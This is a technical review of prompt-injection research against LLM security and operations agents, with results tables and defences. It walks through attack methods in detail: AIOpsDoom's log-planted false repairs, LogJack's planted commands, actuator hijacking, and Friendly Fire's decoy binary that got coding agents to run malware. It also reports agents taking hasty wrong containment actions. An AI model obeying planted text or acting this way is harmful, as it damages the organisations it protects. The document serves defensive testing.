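In work presented at the security conference Black Hat Asia in 2026, Nakajima measured how often planted text made a forensic agent hide evidence. The agent had to examine the scheduled tasks on a Windows machine and report anything suspicious. Nakajima tested four models with four wordings of the analyst's request and ran each combination 50 times, for a total of 800 trials.

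The most formal wording set out two steps, listed signs to look for and required an answer in a fixed format, with fields for the verdict, confidence, reasons and suspicious tasks. The most casual wording asked for a quick look and a one-sentence impression. The table shows the share of trials in which the attack succeeded.

| Wording of the request | Qwen3-235B | gpt-oss-120B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite |
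|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact output form | 0% | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| Concise evaluation | 100% | 34% | 10% | 44% |
| Brief review | 100% | 96% | 34% | 72% |
| Casual request | 98% | 74% | 0% | 88% |

Qwen3-235B's failure rate went from 0% to 100% when only the request changed. A test that uses one carefully written request can therefore miss a weakness that appears when a hurried analyst types a short question. But casual wording was not always worse. Gemini 2.5 Flash hid the evidence in 34% of brief reviews but in none of the trials with the most casual request.

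Nakajima argues that the formal request protects the model because its exact form leaves little room to change the answer or drift to another goal. But the request also differed in other ways, including its separate steps and its list of warning signs, so the trials cannot isolate the effect of the form. With the formal request, the attack still succeeded in 6 of 50 trials on gpt-oss-120B.

A strict output format may also be weaker against an attacker who expects it. In Nakajima's demonstrations of hiding evidence, the planted text instructed the agent to reply with a fixed sentence, which does not fit a format with separate fields. An attacker who knew the format could instead write text to change the values in those fields. Pandey and Bhujang's results for persona attacks show that a restricted answer can still be wrong. Anyone who chooses a strict format should test it against planted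 text written for that format.

The percentages cover only attempts to hide evidence. Nakajima demonstrated false leads and harmful actions but did not measure how often they succeed.

### Why structured tool results did not protect the agent

In Nakajima's tests, the agent received results from the forensic tool Velociraptor as JSON, a text format that uses brackets and quotation marks to show where each value begins and ends. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, requires this format. JSON can look like a safeguard because the attacker's text is inside a value labelled as data.

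Ordinary software reads JSON with a parser, which applies exact rules about where a value ends. A backslash before a quotation mark inside a value tells the parser to treat the mark as content. A language model instead relies on what it has learned from examples about how the end of a value usually looks. Nakajima's planted text imitated the end of the tool's result and the start of a new one, and the model then treated the attacker's next sentences as coming from outside the evidence.

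Context manipulation in the Watchtower study similarly used fake closing tags and forged notes, which may explain why putting real tags around each field did little to stop it. The real tags reduced the attack's success rate from 96% to 75% on summaries and from 39% to 37% on remediation advice, and made no difference on labels. An organisation should therefore include imitations of its own tool format in the test, even if the agent receives all its data in a structured form.

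### How to read a success rate

A reported success rate depends on what the researchers counted, so that is the first thing to check. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a study of jailbreaking, which means prompting a model to produce content that its developer forbids. The study reported 89% success for a new method and 31% for an older one. However, it counted the new method as successful if any of 392 responses to a request was harmful, while the older method got only one response per request. Chouldechova and colleagues then sent harmful requests without a jailbreak to the model Llama 2 7B, 50 times each. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success.

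Figures from AI developers need the same check. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5 in a web browser, it gave an automated attacker 100 attempts in each test environment. It reported that 1.4% of individual attacks succeeded with improved safeguards, which is not the share of environments in which the attacker eventually succeeded. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* describes a separate test of the same model by the security company Gray Swan, in which strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt and 63% of the time within 100 attempts.

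Errors in scoring can also distort a rate. Researchers often use another model to judge whether an attack succeeded, which is harder for a summary than for a label. Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected measured rate as

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

where α is the true success rate, TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. With a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 10%, a true rate of 2% would appear as about 12%. A person should therefore check the judge's decisions when the measured rate is low, because most of the apparent successes may be mistakes.

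How often prompt injection succeeds depends heavily on the age and choice of model. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes July 2026 results for Claude Opus 5, in which attackers succeeded 0.2% of the time on one attempt and 2.0% within 15. On the same benchmark, the rate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 20.0% within 15 attempts. Anthropic produced the figures for both its own model and its competitor's. OpenAI's own tests of indirect prompt injection gave an average of 3.77% for Sol, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, which notes that this is not the probability of a breach in real use.

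These newer results suggest that the Watchtower percentages are too high for the most resistant models of 2026. But many SOCs may use other models. Summarising logs at high volume favours cheap models, and Nakajima looked for ones that could run offline so that sensitive evidence would not leave the organisation. The same planted text can affect models very differently. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested one set of log texts on eight models in agents that run commands, and the attack success rate ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 86.2% for Llama 3.3 70B.

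A good result in one setting may not carry over to another. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attack attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. A developer's figures for coding or web browsing therefore cannot replace a test on security logs.

The result of a test depends as much on the attacker as on the model. A fixed attacker uses a prepared set of texts, while an adaptive one changes the texts after seeing how the agent responds. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared the two on an agent built on a Claude 3.5 Sonnet model from October 2024. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest one the testers developed for that model succeeded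 81% of the time. The testers developed the new attacks on some tasks and measured them on others, so the increase does not come from fitting the text to particular tasks.

A stronger attacker can also raise the attack success rate against the same model. In a copy of an earlier test, OpenAI's automated attacker, GPT-Red, succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human attackers. A low success rate for a fixed set of attack texts is therefore weak evidence of safety, especially if the texts were public when the developer trained the model.

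Few SOCs can develop a new attack for every model, but they can reuse strong ones. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes more than 250,000 attack attempts against 13 models, with at least one success against each. Attacks that worked on the more resistant models often worked on the less resistant ones, but the reverse was not true. Attacks that succeeded against a resistant model are therefore a good starting set for testing a weaker one.

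A test with few trials cannot show that an attack's success rate is very low. Three of the models in Nakajima's study had no successful attacks in 50 trials with the exact form, but a true rate of about 6% could still produce that result. It takes about 300 trials without a successful attack to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. Those trials should cover different records, fields and wordings, because results from a single record may not apply to others.

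### Repeated attempts

An outsider who can send one web request can usually send twenty. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. The probability that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n, so the probability that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

Under the strongest defence in the Watchtower study, the average attack success rate was p = 0.118. At that rate, the probability that all n = 20 attempts fail is 0.882^20, or about 0.08, so the attacker has about a 92% chance of at least one success. Six attempts are enough to raise that chance above 50%.

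The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. Tests that repeated the attacks found lower success rates than the formula predicts, as the table shows.

| Test | Success on one attempt | Number of attempts | Formula's prediction | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 (Schneier on Security) | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (The Decoder) | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
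| Claude Opus 4.5 (The Decoder) | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards (VentureBeat) | 17.8% | 200 | Nearly 100% | 78.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, five tasks (CAISI) | 57% | 25 | Nearly 100% | 80% |

One reason is that some cases are much easier to attack than others. Suppose each attempt has a 23.6% chance of success on half the alerts an agent handles and no chance on the other half, so the average is still 11.8%. After 20 attempts on every alert, the attacker has succeeded on almost all the vulnerable alerts and none of the immune ones. That is about 50% overall, compared with 92% if every alert had the same 11.8% chance. Success rates also varied widely across CAISI's five tasks, with some far above the 57% average and others far below it.

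An attacker may also gain very little by sending the same log entry again. Pandey and Bhujang ran GPT-4o-mini at temperature 0, a setting at which a model picks the most probable next token and so tends to give the same answer to the same input. To gain from more attempts, the attacker would have to change the wording, the field or the attack that the entry records.

An attacker can also do better than the formula by learning from each failure or starting with a strong method. Context manipulation succeeded on 38% of summaries even with fixed output, compared with an average of 11.8%. But an attacker who writes to a log from outside usually cannot see the agent's verdict, and so learns little from failure. Each failed attempt also leaves planted text in the records, where an analyst may find it.

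The formula applies to an attacker who needs only one success, such as a single false lead. An intruder whose activity raises five separate alerts may need the agent to dismiss all of them. If the agent has a 68% chance of dismissing each alert, again assuming independence, it has about a 15% chance of dismissing all five (0.68^5). That chance could be much higher if the agent reads the alerts together, because one planted text could then affect every verdict. A test of hidden detections should therefore replay a whole intrusion, with all the alerts it would raise, and count how often the agent reports none of it.

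## Testing agents that run commands

If an LLM agent can run commands, one planted sentence may lead it to add a firewall rule, suspend an account or install a program. An analyst can check a false summary before acting on it, but a command may take effect within seconds. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (2026) points out that a recommendation to block an address or stop a process may be carried out on every endpoint, so an attacker who induces such a recommendation can make the organisation cause its own outage.

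There is little sign of this in real networks so far. According to OODA Loop's *Adversaries hijacked AI security tools at 90+ organizations*, attackers planted prompts in legitimate AI tools at more than 90 organisations in 2025 and stole credentials and cryptocurrency. Those tools could read data but not change firewall rules. Newer SOC agents can change them, but OODA Loop knew of no exploitation of these agents at scale when it published its brief in April 2026. Most of the evidence therefore comes from experiments.

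### How AIOpsDoom turns an error into a repair

Many companies use LLM agents to keep their online services running, a practice called AIOps (AI for IT operations). When a service fails, the agent reads telemetry, looks for the cause and proposes or carries out a repair. *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos et al., 2026) introduces AIOpsDoom, an automated attack on these agents. The attacker can use the target's public website like any visitor, but has no privileged access and does not know which model or agent the organisation uses.

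The attack has six steps:

1. The attacker studies the public site, learns what software it runs and picks a change that would weaken it, such as going back to a version with a known flaw.
2. The attacker writes a short text in two parts. One part gives a plausible cause for the errors that the attack is about to create, and the other gives a repair that fits this cause.
3. A program finds every form and address on the site that accepts input. It then sends malformed requests with the text in each field, and asks for pages that do not exist. Applications often log a failed request together with the input that caused it, because engineers need that input to find the fault.
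4. The flood of failures raises an alert. In the main experiment, this took more than 100 errors within 60 seconds.
5. The alert starts the agent, which collects telemetry and so reads the planted text among the error messages.
6. The agent submits the attacker's cause and repair as its own conclusion. Once a person or another program carries out the repair, the attacker can exploit the weakness.

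In one demonstration on a social networking application, the agent requested telemetry six times and received the planted text on the fifth. The text was in a log entry recording a failed attempt to follow a nonexistent user. In place of a username, the entry contained an explanation of why the site was failing and how to fix it. The agent reported that an outdated web server had caused the errors, and its remedy was to install software from a source the attacker had named.

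The researchers had set up the web server and its application without faults, so the attacker's requests had caused the errors. The agent should have concluded that somebody was probing the site. Intruders usually try to avoid raising alerts, but in this attack the errors are useful because they start the agent and give it real symptoms that the false explanation can account for.

### What the 90% success rate measures

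The researchers attacked three demonstration applications: the social network, an online shop and a hotel booking service. They tested each application with two agent designs, two models and three goals, and ran all 36 combinations five times, for a total of 180 trials. The paper reports an average attack success rate of 90%, but it also lists 20 failed runs, which would make the rate 89%.

| What varied | Attack success rate |
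|---|---|
| Application | Social network 97%, online shop 92%, hotel booking 82% |
| Agent design | ReAct 91%, Flash 89% |
| Model | GPT-4o 96%, GPT-4.1 84% |
| Attacker's goal | Downgrade to a vulnerable version 93%, add a hostile software source 88%, weaken a security setting 88% |

A trial counted as a success if the agent submitted a repair that matched the attacker's. Another model, OpenAI's o4-mini, judged the match, and the researchers found no mistakes in the 20 runs they checked by hand. The 90% is therefore the share of trials in which the agent submitted the attacker's repair, not the share that ended in a break-in. If a person has to approve the repair, they could still reject it. The researchers wrote the repairs to look like ordinary maintenance but did not test how often people would approve them.

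The hotel service was the hardest target because an attacker could plant text only in its traces, which record the addresses of requests. Web addresses replace spaces and punctuation with codes, which damaged the text so much that the agent often ignored it. The attack succeeded more often on the online shop, even though the shop recorded only about 6 planted entries per 100 requests, compared with about 22 at the hotel service. Testers should therefore examine planted text in the form the agent receives, because a few intact copies can be more effective than many damaged ones.

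The attack can also work without an alert. When the researchers had the Flash agent, running GPT-4.1, carry out a routine inspection without telling it that anything was wrong, the attack succeeded in 11 of 15 trials.

The GPT-4o version dates from August 2024 and GPT-4.1 from April 2025, so 90% is not an estimate for a product current in 2026. Pasquini and colleagues expect the method to work against SOC agents as well, because these agents read the same kinds of records in the same kind of loop, but they did not test any. A SOC agent may be harder to fool because it is instructed to look for attackers, whereas an AIOps agent looks for faults and may not consider that someone caused the errors on purpose.

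### LogJack and the exact command

AIOpsDoom measures whether an agent adopts a repair, while Shah's LogJack benchmark, from April 2026, measures whether a model itself issues a planted command. LogJack tested eight models as debugging assistants for a cloud service, with tools for reading logs and running commands. The 32 attack texts were in application logs, error reports, software build output and similar records. Each contained a harmful command, such as one to widen an account's permissions, send data out or run a program from the internet. The test software intercepted every command, so none took effect.

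Shah ran each text five times per model, for 160 trials per model under each set of instructions. The main measure counts a trial only if the model's first dangerous command was an exact copy of the planted one. The other columns in the table show how often the model issued any dangerous command, how often it flagged the attack, and what happened under a different instruction and on harmless records.

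| Model | Copied the planted command | Issued any dangerous command | Flagged the attack | Copied the command when told not to execute fixes | Issued a dangerous command on harmless records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 0% | 30.0% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 6% | 1.9% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 9% | 0% | 2% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 9% | 0.6% | 0% |
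| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 10% | 0% | 4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 21% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 80% | 0.6% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 72% | 0% | 0% |

A tester who searches an agent's record only for the planted command can miss most of the trials in which the agent issued a dangerous command. Devstral 2 copied the planted command in 15.6% of trials but issued some dangerous command in 57.5%.

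Adding an instruction to the operator's prompt to report findings and not execute any fixes made a large difference. With it, seven of the eight models copied the planted command in fewer than 2% of trials. This precaution is easy to add for an agent that only investigates, but an agent that must make repairs cannot use it. The instruction also leaves the model's tools in place, and Llama 3.3 70B still used them to run the planted command in 30% of trials.

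Shah also tried the opposite instruction, telling the model to execute any fix it identified. Six of the attack texts were designed to make the model run the attacker's code, which gave 30 trials per model. GPT-4o ran it in 22 trials under the ordinary prompt and 28 when told to execute fixes. Four other models also ran it more often with this instruction, but Llama's count fell from 29 to 19. The two Claude models never ran it under any prompt.

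One independent researcher built LogJack and wrote its attack texts by hand. The test used simple text patterns to identify dangerous commands, and nobody checked how accurate the patterns were. Each trial ended at the first dangerous command, so the results do not show what an agent would have done next. The tools accepted any command, and an agent with narrower tools could do less harm.

### Harmful actions without an attack

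The last column of the table comes from ten records that contained no attack. Some described incidents that engineers had already resolved and listed the steps they had taken. These tested whether a model would repeat old repairs, which is hazardous even when nobody is attacking the network. Across all ten records, Llama 3.3 70B issued a dangerous command in 22 of 50 trials and Claude Opus 4.6 in 9.

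Claude Opus 4.6 issued dangerous commands slightly less often on attack texts (15.6%) than on harmless records (18%), so there is no sign that the attacks made it more dangerous overall. Only the planted commands it copied exactly, in 8.8% of trials, clearly came from the attacker. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never copied a planted command, but it issued other dangerous commands in 19.4% of attack trials and in none of the harmless ones, which suggests that the planted text did affect its behaviour.

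Barnes (2026), in *OpenSec*, found similar haste in a simulator for incident response. The agent investigates an intrusion as it advances from a phishing email to stolen credentials, then to other machines, and finally to an attempt to take data. It has 15 steps in which it can search logs, read emails and alerts, isolate a machine, block a domain or reset a user's account. The containment score depends only on the actions the agent executes, not on what it writes in its report. Four models each played 40 episodes.

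| Model | Episodes with any containment action | Episodes with a wrong containment action | Average step of the first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 4.1 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 92.5% | 65% | 9.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 75% | 57.5% | 8.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45% | 10.6 |

When the models acted, they identified the real threat, but they often acted against other targets too. They checked trusted evidence about the target before 38% to 54% of their actions. Barnes describes Sonnet 4.5 as partly calibrated because it waited longer and took wrong actions in the fewest episodes. Much of that advantage comes from acting less often. Among episodes in which a model took any containment action, the share with a wrong one was 72% for Sonnet 4.5, 70% for DeepSeek 3.2, 77% for Gemini 3 and 83% for GPT-5.2.

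Every episode contained planted text, so there is no baseline without it. Barnes separately counted the episodes in which an agent acted on a target named only in that text. The highest rate for any type of planted text was 25%, far below the rates of wrong containment, so most of the wrong actions were probably the models' own mistakes. The prompt may have contributed to these mistakes, because it listed every containment tool with examples of its use. Because the models act hastily, an attacker may be able to get an innocent server taken offline just by making it look suspicious.

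### Flagging an attack and then acting

An agent can warn about planted text and still do harm, but the totals Shah presents as evidence from the two Claude models do not prove this. Opus 4.6 flagged the attack in 80% of trials and issued dangerous commands in 15.6%. Because these figures add up to less than 100%, the warnings and the dangerous commands could have occurred in entirely separate trials. The same is true of Sonnet 4.6.

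In one of LogJack's examples, Gemini 2.5 Pro called planted text suspicious and removed the part that would have sent data to an outside address. It then issued the rest of the command, which would have changed a setting on a production system. A reviewer who read only the warning would have thought the agent had handled the attack well.

A tester therefore needs to record the warning and the action together for every trial, in order to measure the share of flagged trials in which the agent went on to do harm. LogJack's totals do not give this share.

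### Actuator hijacking

Xuan Dong Nguyen tested a SOC system in which a language model reads alerts and logs, decides what to do and sends firewall rules to the monitored machines without a person in between. Nguyen uses the term "actuator hijacking" for attacks in which planted log text makes such a system take a harmful privileged action. The attacker has no access to the SOC and only needs to cause activity that a monitored machine will log, which any attack does anyway.

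Eight automated attack scenarios hijacked the undefended system three times. In one case the system blocked the gateway that connects the network to the outside, cutting off the organisation it was protecting. With Nguyen's full defence, which accepts the details of an action only from trusted fields in the log, none of the eight scenarios hijacked the system.

As far as Nguyen knows, this is the first demonstration of the whole chain on a deployed detection and response system. That is its main value, because AIOpsDoom and LogJack used demonstration applications and intercepted commands. The results are weak evidence of how often such attacks succeed. Even if the eight scenarios were a random sample of possible attacks, three successes would be compatible with a true rate from about 9% to 76%. The study also covers only one model and one installation, as Nguyen acknowledges.

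The gateway is a useful test case for other organisations. Blocking an address is a routine response that automated responders may carry out thousands of times, but it causes an outage when every other machine depends on the blocked address. A test should therefore include planted text that describes the gateway, the name servers and the login servers as malicious, and check whether the agent acts against them.

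### Friendly Fire

An attacker can also reach an agent that runs commands when it reviews code. AI Now Institute demonstrated this on 8 July 2026 with an attack it calls Friendly Fire. The attack targeted two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which companies also use to look for security flaws. Both ran in modes that approve most commands automatically. A separate AI classifier checks each command and refers only those it flags as risky to a person.

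The researchers, Heidy Khlaaf and Boyan Milanov, took a copy of geopy, an open-source library for looking up map coordinates, and added a few files:

- a note in the library's main documentation file, which recommended a security checker to contributors
- the checker itself, a script that referred to several well-known tools for checking code
- a hostile program in compiled form, which the script started
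- the readable source code of a harmless program with the same name.

The last file was a decoy. The researchers had seen that Claude Code often inspects a compiled program before running it, so they copied text from the harmless source code into the hostile program to make the two appear to match.

A user then asked the agent to perform security testing on the library. The agent read the documentation, opened the script, compared the program with the decoy and judged both safe. It ran the script as part of the review without asking for approval, and the script started the hostile program on the user's machine. In some runs, the agent started the program directly.

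AI Now Institute wrote the attack for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but it also worked without changes on Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8, and Codex with GPT-5.5. In some runs, Sonnet 5 recognised that the added files did not belong to the original library, and in others Opus 4.8 found that the program did not match its supposed source, but both models ran the program anyway.

The demonstration shows that the attack can work on four models from two companies, but not how often it works. The researchers repeated it "numerous times, with success" but did not publish the number of attempts or failures. They stopped once the hostile program had run, and did not try to gain higher privileges, spread to other machines or escape from a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach. The wording of the request may also matter, because an agent asked to do "security testing" could reasonably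 run the project's own checks. AI Now Institute reports no trials in which the user told the agent to read the code without running any of it.

The Hacker News' *Top AI Agents Built to Catch Malicious Code Can Be Tricked Into Running It* (2026) reports that the attack works only when an agent in a self-approving mode reviews code from outside. Users have to switch these modes on. The article also reports that there is no patch to wait for, since AI Now Institute regards the weakness as part of the design.

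The attack falls outside both companies' policies for reporting security flaws. AI Now Institute contacted them anyway and offered to help them reproduce it.

AI Now Institute uses the result to argue against giving such agents untrusted data. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*, Eljan Mahammadli of Polygraf AI reads it more narrowly. He agrees that a model update cannot fix the problem, but he blames a common setup in which one process reads untrusted data, runs commands and has access to sensitive systems, with only a classifier as protection. The experiment is consistent with his explanation, but it did not compare this setup with one that divides those abilities between separate processes.

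### Why disguised repairs work where blunt commands fail

Pasquini and colleagues made the most direct comparison. They collected ten stock injection phrases from public sources, including orders to disregard earlier instructions and requests framed as fiction. They attached the harmful repair to each phrase and planted the result as in the main experiment. They used the easiest setting for the attacker, which combined the social network with GPT-4o and had GPT-4o's external safeguards switched off.

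The researchers tried each phrase three times, and no attempt succeeded. The agent identified the text as hostile and proposed countermeasures in 53.6% of the trials, ignored the text and investigated the errors in 42.9%, and ran out of steps in the remaining 3.6%. With only about 30 trials, the true success rate could be as high as 10%, but even that is far below the rate for disguised repairs.

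The other studies point the same way, as the table shows.

| Study | Blunt instruction | Disguised instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Pasquini and colleagues, social network | 0% | 97% |
| Barnes, range across four models | 0% to 7% | 15% to 25% |
| Shah, GPT-4o on one text of each kind | 0 of 5 trials | 5 of 5 trials |

Friendly Fire reports no rates, but Claude Code had earlier stopped a much cruder attempt, in which the maintainer of another library planted an instruction to delete code. The Watchtower study found the same pattern in agents that only report, where fake authority and imitated formatting worked but direct attempts to override instructions mostly failed.

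A likely reason is that following a blunt instruction would mean abandoning the task, while following an instruction disguised as a repair appears to complete it. The operator has asked for a cause and a remedy, and the planted text supplies both. Pasquini and colleagues call this adversarial reward-hacking. Reward hacking means taking a shortcut that satisfies the measure of success without doing the intended work, and here the attacker plants the shortcut.

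Developers also train models to resist the best-known injection phrases, and Pasquini and colleagues think this is probably why their stock phrases failed. An injection disguised as a repair contains none of those phrases. It also resembles text that an agent may properly use, because real error messages often suggest a fix and real incident reports list the steps that worked. In LogJack, Devstral 2's output justified widening an account's permissions with the words "The resolution is documented in the logs".

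These experiments do not show how much each reason contributes, because the disguised texts in AIOpsDoom both left out the stock phrases' suspicious opening and added a plausible cause. A third set of trials using the repair alone, with neither the opening nor the cause, would separate the two effects. Several of the stock phrases also came from attempts to make chatbots misbehave and would look odd in any server log, which makes them a weak baseline.

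Barnes also tried complex texts that used several steps or several languages. These succeeded in 0% to 10% of cases, less often than simple texts that fitted the incident. A text's relevance to the case the agent is working on seems to matter more than its complexity. In AIOpsDoom, the attacker creates both the incident and the explanation, which makes it easier to match them.

### How far newer models resist

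Newer models resist openly harmful commands better. In AIOpsDoom, the attack success rate fell from 96% with GPT-4o to 84% with GPT-4.1, which more often recognised that the planted entries made no sense. In LogJack, GPT-4o copied the planted command in 52.5% of trials, compared with 8.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 and none for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Scoring also affects the results. GPT-4o looks far safer in LogJack than in AIOpsDoom because LogJack counts only exact copies of a command.

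Progress is uneven, however, so an organisation cannot infer a model's resistance from its release date or general ability. Claude Opus 4.6 copied planted commands that Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model in the same family, did not. Kimi K2.5 copied few planted commands but issued some kind of dangerous command in 42.5% of trials.

The tests of Claude Sonnet 4.6 are the clearest warning against relying on one good result. The model copied none of the planted commands in 160 trials in LogJack, but it ran a hostile program in Friendly Fire. LogJack's commands openly widen permissions or run code from an outside address, so the model can recognise the harm by reading them. In Friendly Fire, the visible action is running a project's security checker, and the harm is inside a compiled program that the attacker had prepared to pass inspection.

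The two tests also used different software around the model and different requests, so the disguise may not be the only reason their results differ. Treating a low score on visible commands as evidence about hidden ones would still be unsafe. Incident responders also encounter hidden harm. "Install the latest update" and "restore the previous configuration" are ordinary repairs, but their safety depends on what the update or configuration contains.

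None of these studies tested Claude Opus 5, for which Anthropic reported low injection rates in July 2026. The most recent models they tested were Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and the evidence on those two is limited to demonstrations without a success rate. It is therefore unknown how often the best models of late 2026 would accept a well-disguised malicious repair.

### Building a test for an agent that acts

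The tester first has to decide whether to run the agent's commands. Intercepting them with test software, as in LogJack, is safe and takes few resources, but the agent then receives an artificial response, and its next actions may be a reaction to that response. The tester can instead let the commands run on a disposable copy of the system and rebuild it after every trial, as Pasquini and colleagues did with fresh virtual machines. This takes more resources, but the tester can see whether one bad command leads to others, and whether the agent notices the damage and reverses it.

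Scoring should compare the state of the system before and after each trial. Searching for the planted command misses harmful commands that the model worded differently, and fixed patterns for dangerous commands miss harmful actions that look routine. The tester can list beforehand the accounts, machines and settings that the agent has no reason to touch in a given case, then count any changes to them. Commands that the agent only recommends need a separate count, since another program may execute them later.

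The best source of attack texts is the organisation's own repair procedures. For example, the procedure for a failing login service might be to restart it and, if that fails, return to the previous version. A planted text that blames the latest version and recommends an older one would fit this procedure closely. The tester should also try a blunt text that asks for the same change through the same field. If both attacks fail, the tester should check that the texts reached the model before concluding that the agent resisted them.

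At least one test attack should hide the harm behind an action that looks acceptable, such as running a script or applying a configuration file that a tester has altered. The altered file can do something harmless but easy to detect, such as writing a marker to the disk. The files that AI Now Institute published for reproducing Friendly Fire likewise replace the hostile program with a harmless one.

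Tests should include as many trials with harmless records as with attacks. The harmless records should include closed incidents with their old commands, real faults that call for a repair, and suspicious but innocent activity by important servers. An agent that never acts would pass every attack test, so the real faults test whether it can still do its job.

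## Limiting what a manipulated agent can do

Planted text can do harm only if it reaches the model and changes its output, and the most serious outcomes also require the agent to act on that output. A defender can intervene at each of these points. Syed and colleagues warn that results for defences at different points are not directly comparable, so a low attack success rate for one defence does not make the others unnecessary.

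### Cleaning the input

Pasquini and colleagues, who built the AIOpsDoom attack, also built AIOpsShield, a defence that removes outsiders' text from telemetry before the agent reads it. An application writes its logs in a limited number of fixed formats, so a defender can work out in advance which parts of each format an outsider can fill.

The setup takes place before the agent goes into service:

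1. The defender runs AIOpsDoom's own search program against the application to find every form and address that accepts input, then adds any that it missed.
2. The program submits a harmless, unique string in every field it can change.
3. AIOpsShield collects the logs, metrics and traces and looks for that string, including copies with different capital letters or in a common encoding.
4. For each entry that contains the string, a language model writes a template, which is a pattern that splits the entry into named parts such as the time, the error code and the username. AIOpsShield marks the parts that held the string as untrusted.

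Real attack text may contain characters that the unique string lacked, so the software also tests each template on five versions of the entry filled with random characters. The setup uses no text from outsiders, so an attacker cannot manipulate the model that writes the templates.

Once the agent is running, AIOpsShield intercepts each tool result, compares it with the templates, and replaces the untrusted parts with labels such as "User#12" before the agent receives it. The same value always gets the same label, so the agent can still see that 40 failed logins used the same username. Analysts can read the original log.

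The setup produced 84 templates for the social network, 12 for the hotel service and 132 for the online shop. When Pasquini and colleagues repeated their attacks with AIOpsShield in place, none succeeded. They also tested whether AIOpsShield made an agent less useful when no attack was under way. The Flash agent with GPT-4.1 tried each of 12 tasks three times, and succeeded in 18 of 36 attempts without AIOpsShield and 17 of 36 with it.

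That difference is negligible, but the test could not have shown much of a loss in performance. The agent failed five of the 12 tasks every time even without AIOpsShield. All 12 involved either a wrong network port or an unregistered database user, and an agent can find both faults without reading anything a visitor typed. The attacks were the same as before, so the study does not show how well AIOpsShield would resist an attacker who looked for gaps in it.

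Such gaps could arise if the setup misses a field, a log entry has no regular structure, or a template fails to match a real entry. Pasquini and colleagues therefore recommend that a person check the templates. A new version of the application may also log new fields, so the defender would have to repeat the setup after each release. AIOpsShield does not protect against text that arrives by another route, such as a compromised tool.

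### When the removed text is evidence

A security analyst often needs a visitor's exact words, which an engineer repairing a faulty service rarely does. In the web server case, the command line shows whether the intruder listed files or downloaded a program, but a label such as "Command#7" does not. *Parser-Free Querying of Security Logs* (2026), which describes a tool that searches logs with code written by a model, points out that an analyst would typically need to think about an attacker's log lines anyway. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) argues that cloud providers are right to record such text faithfully, but that every program that reads the log then receives the attacker's text.

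A SOC can decide field by field whether to replace text an attacker may have written with a label before the agent sees it. In a wave of failed logins, a label can usually replace the browser's name. Before replacing the username, ordinary software can work out a few facts about it, such as whether it belongs to a real employee, so that the agent receives the useful evidence without the attacker's words. No short list of facts can replace command lines, scripts or the text of suspicious emails, so some model or person has to read the original.

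Removing only suspicious phrases preserves more evidence but protects less. The filter that Pandey and Bhujang tested worked this way, and many attacks on summaries still succeeded. *Architecting the Secure AI-SOC* (2026) adds a decoder to Wazuh, an open-source system for collecting logs and raising alerts. The decoder looks for known injection phrases and unusual structure. When it finds planted text, it cleans the entry and raises a high-severity alert. This makes better use of the same idea, because an ordinary username would not normally contain instructions for a model, so finding them is evidence of an attack. However, the decoder can only report text that it recognises.

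### Injection detectors

An injection detector is a separate classifier that scans text for planted instructions. An accurate one would leave harmless evidence alone, but two studies found that current detectors miss nearly all planted text in logs.

| Detector | Study | Planted text detected |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure Prompt Shield | Shah | 1 of 32 |
| Google Model Armor | Shah | 0 of 32 |
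| Protect AI's DeBERTa classifier | Shah | 1 of 32 |
| Microsoft Azure Prompt Shield | Pasquini and colleagues | 0% |
| Meta Prompt Guard 2 | Pasquini and colleagues | 0% |
| DataSentinel | Pasquini and colleagues | 15% |

Shah also tried the guardrails of Amazon's Bedrock service, which do not inspect tool results. The one text that Prompt Shield caught contained an open claim to override the system. Shah reports that the detectors did catch the same texts without the surrounding log format. Shah's explanation is that these classifiers were trained on blunt injection phrases, and that timestamps, service names and error messages make a planted command look like routine operations. A vendor's score on isolated sentences is therefore a poor guide, so a SOC should test a detector on text embedded in the SOC's own logs.

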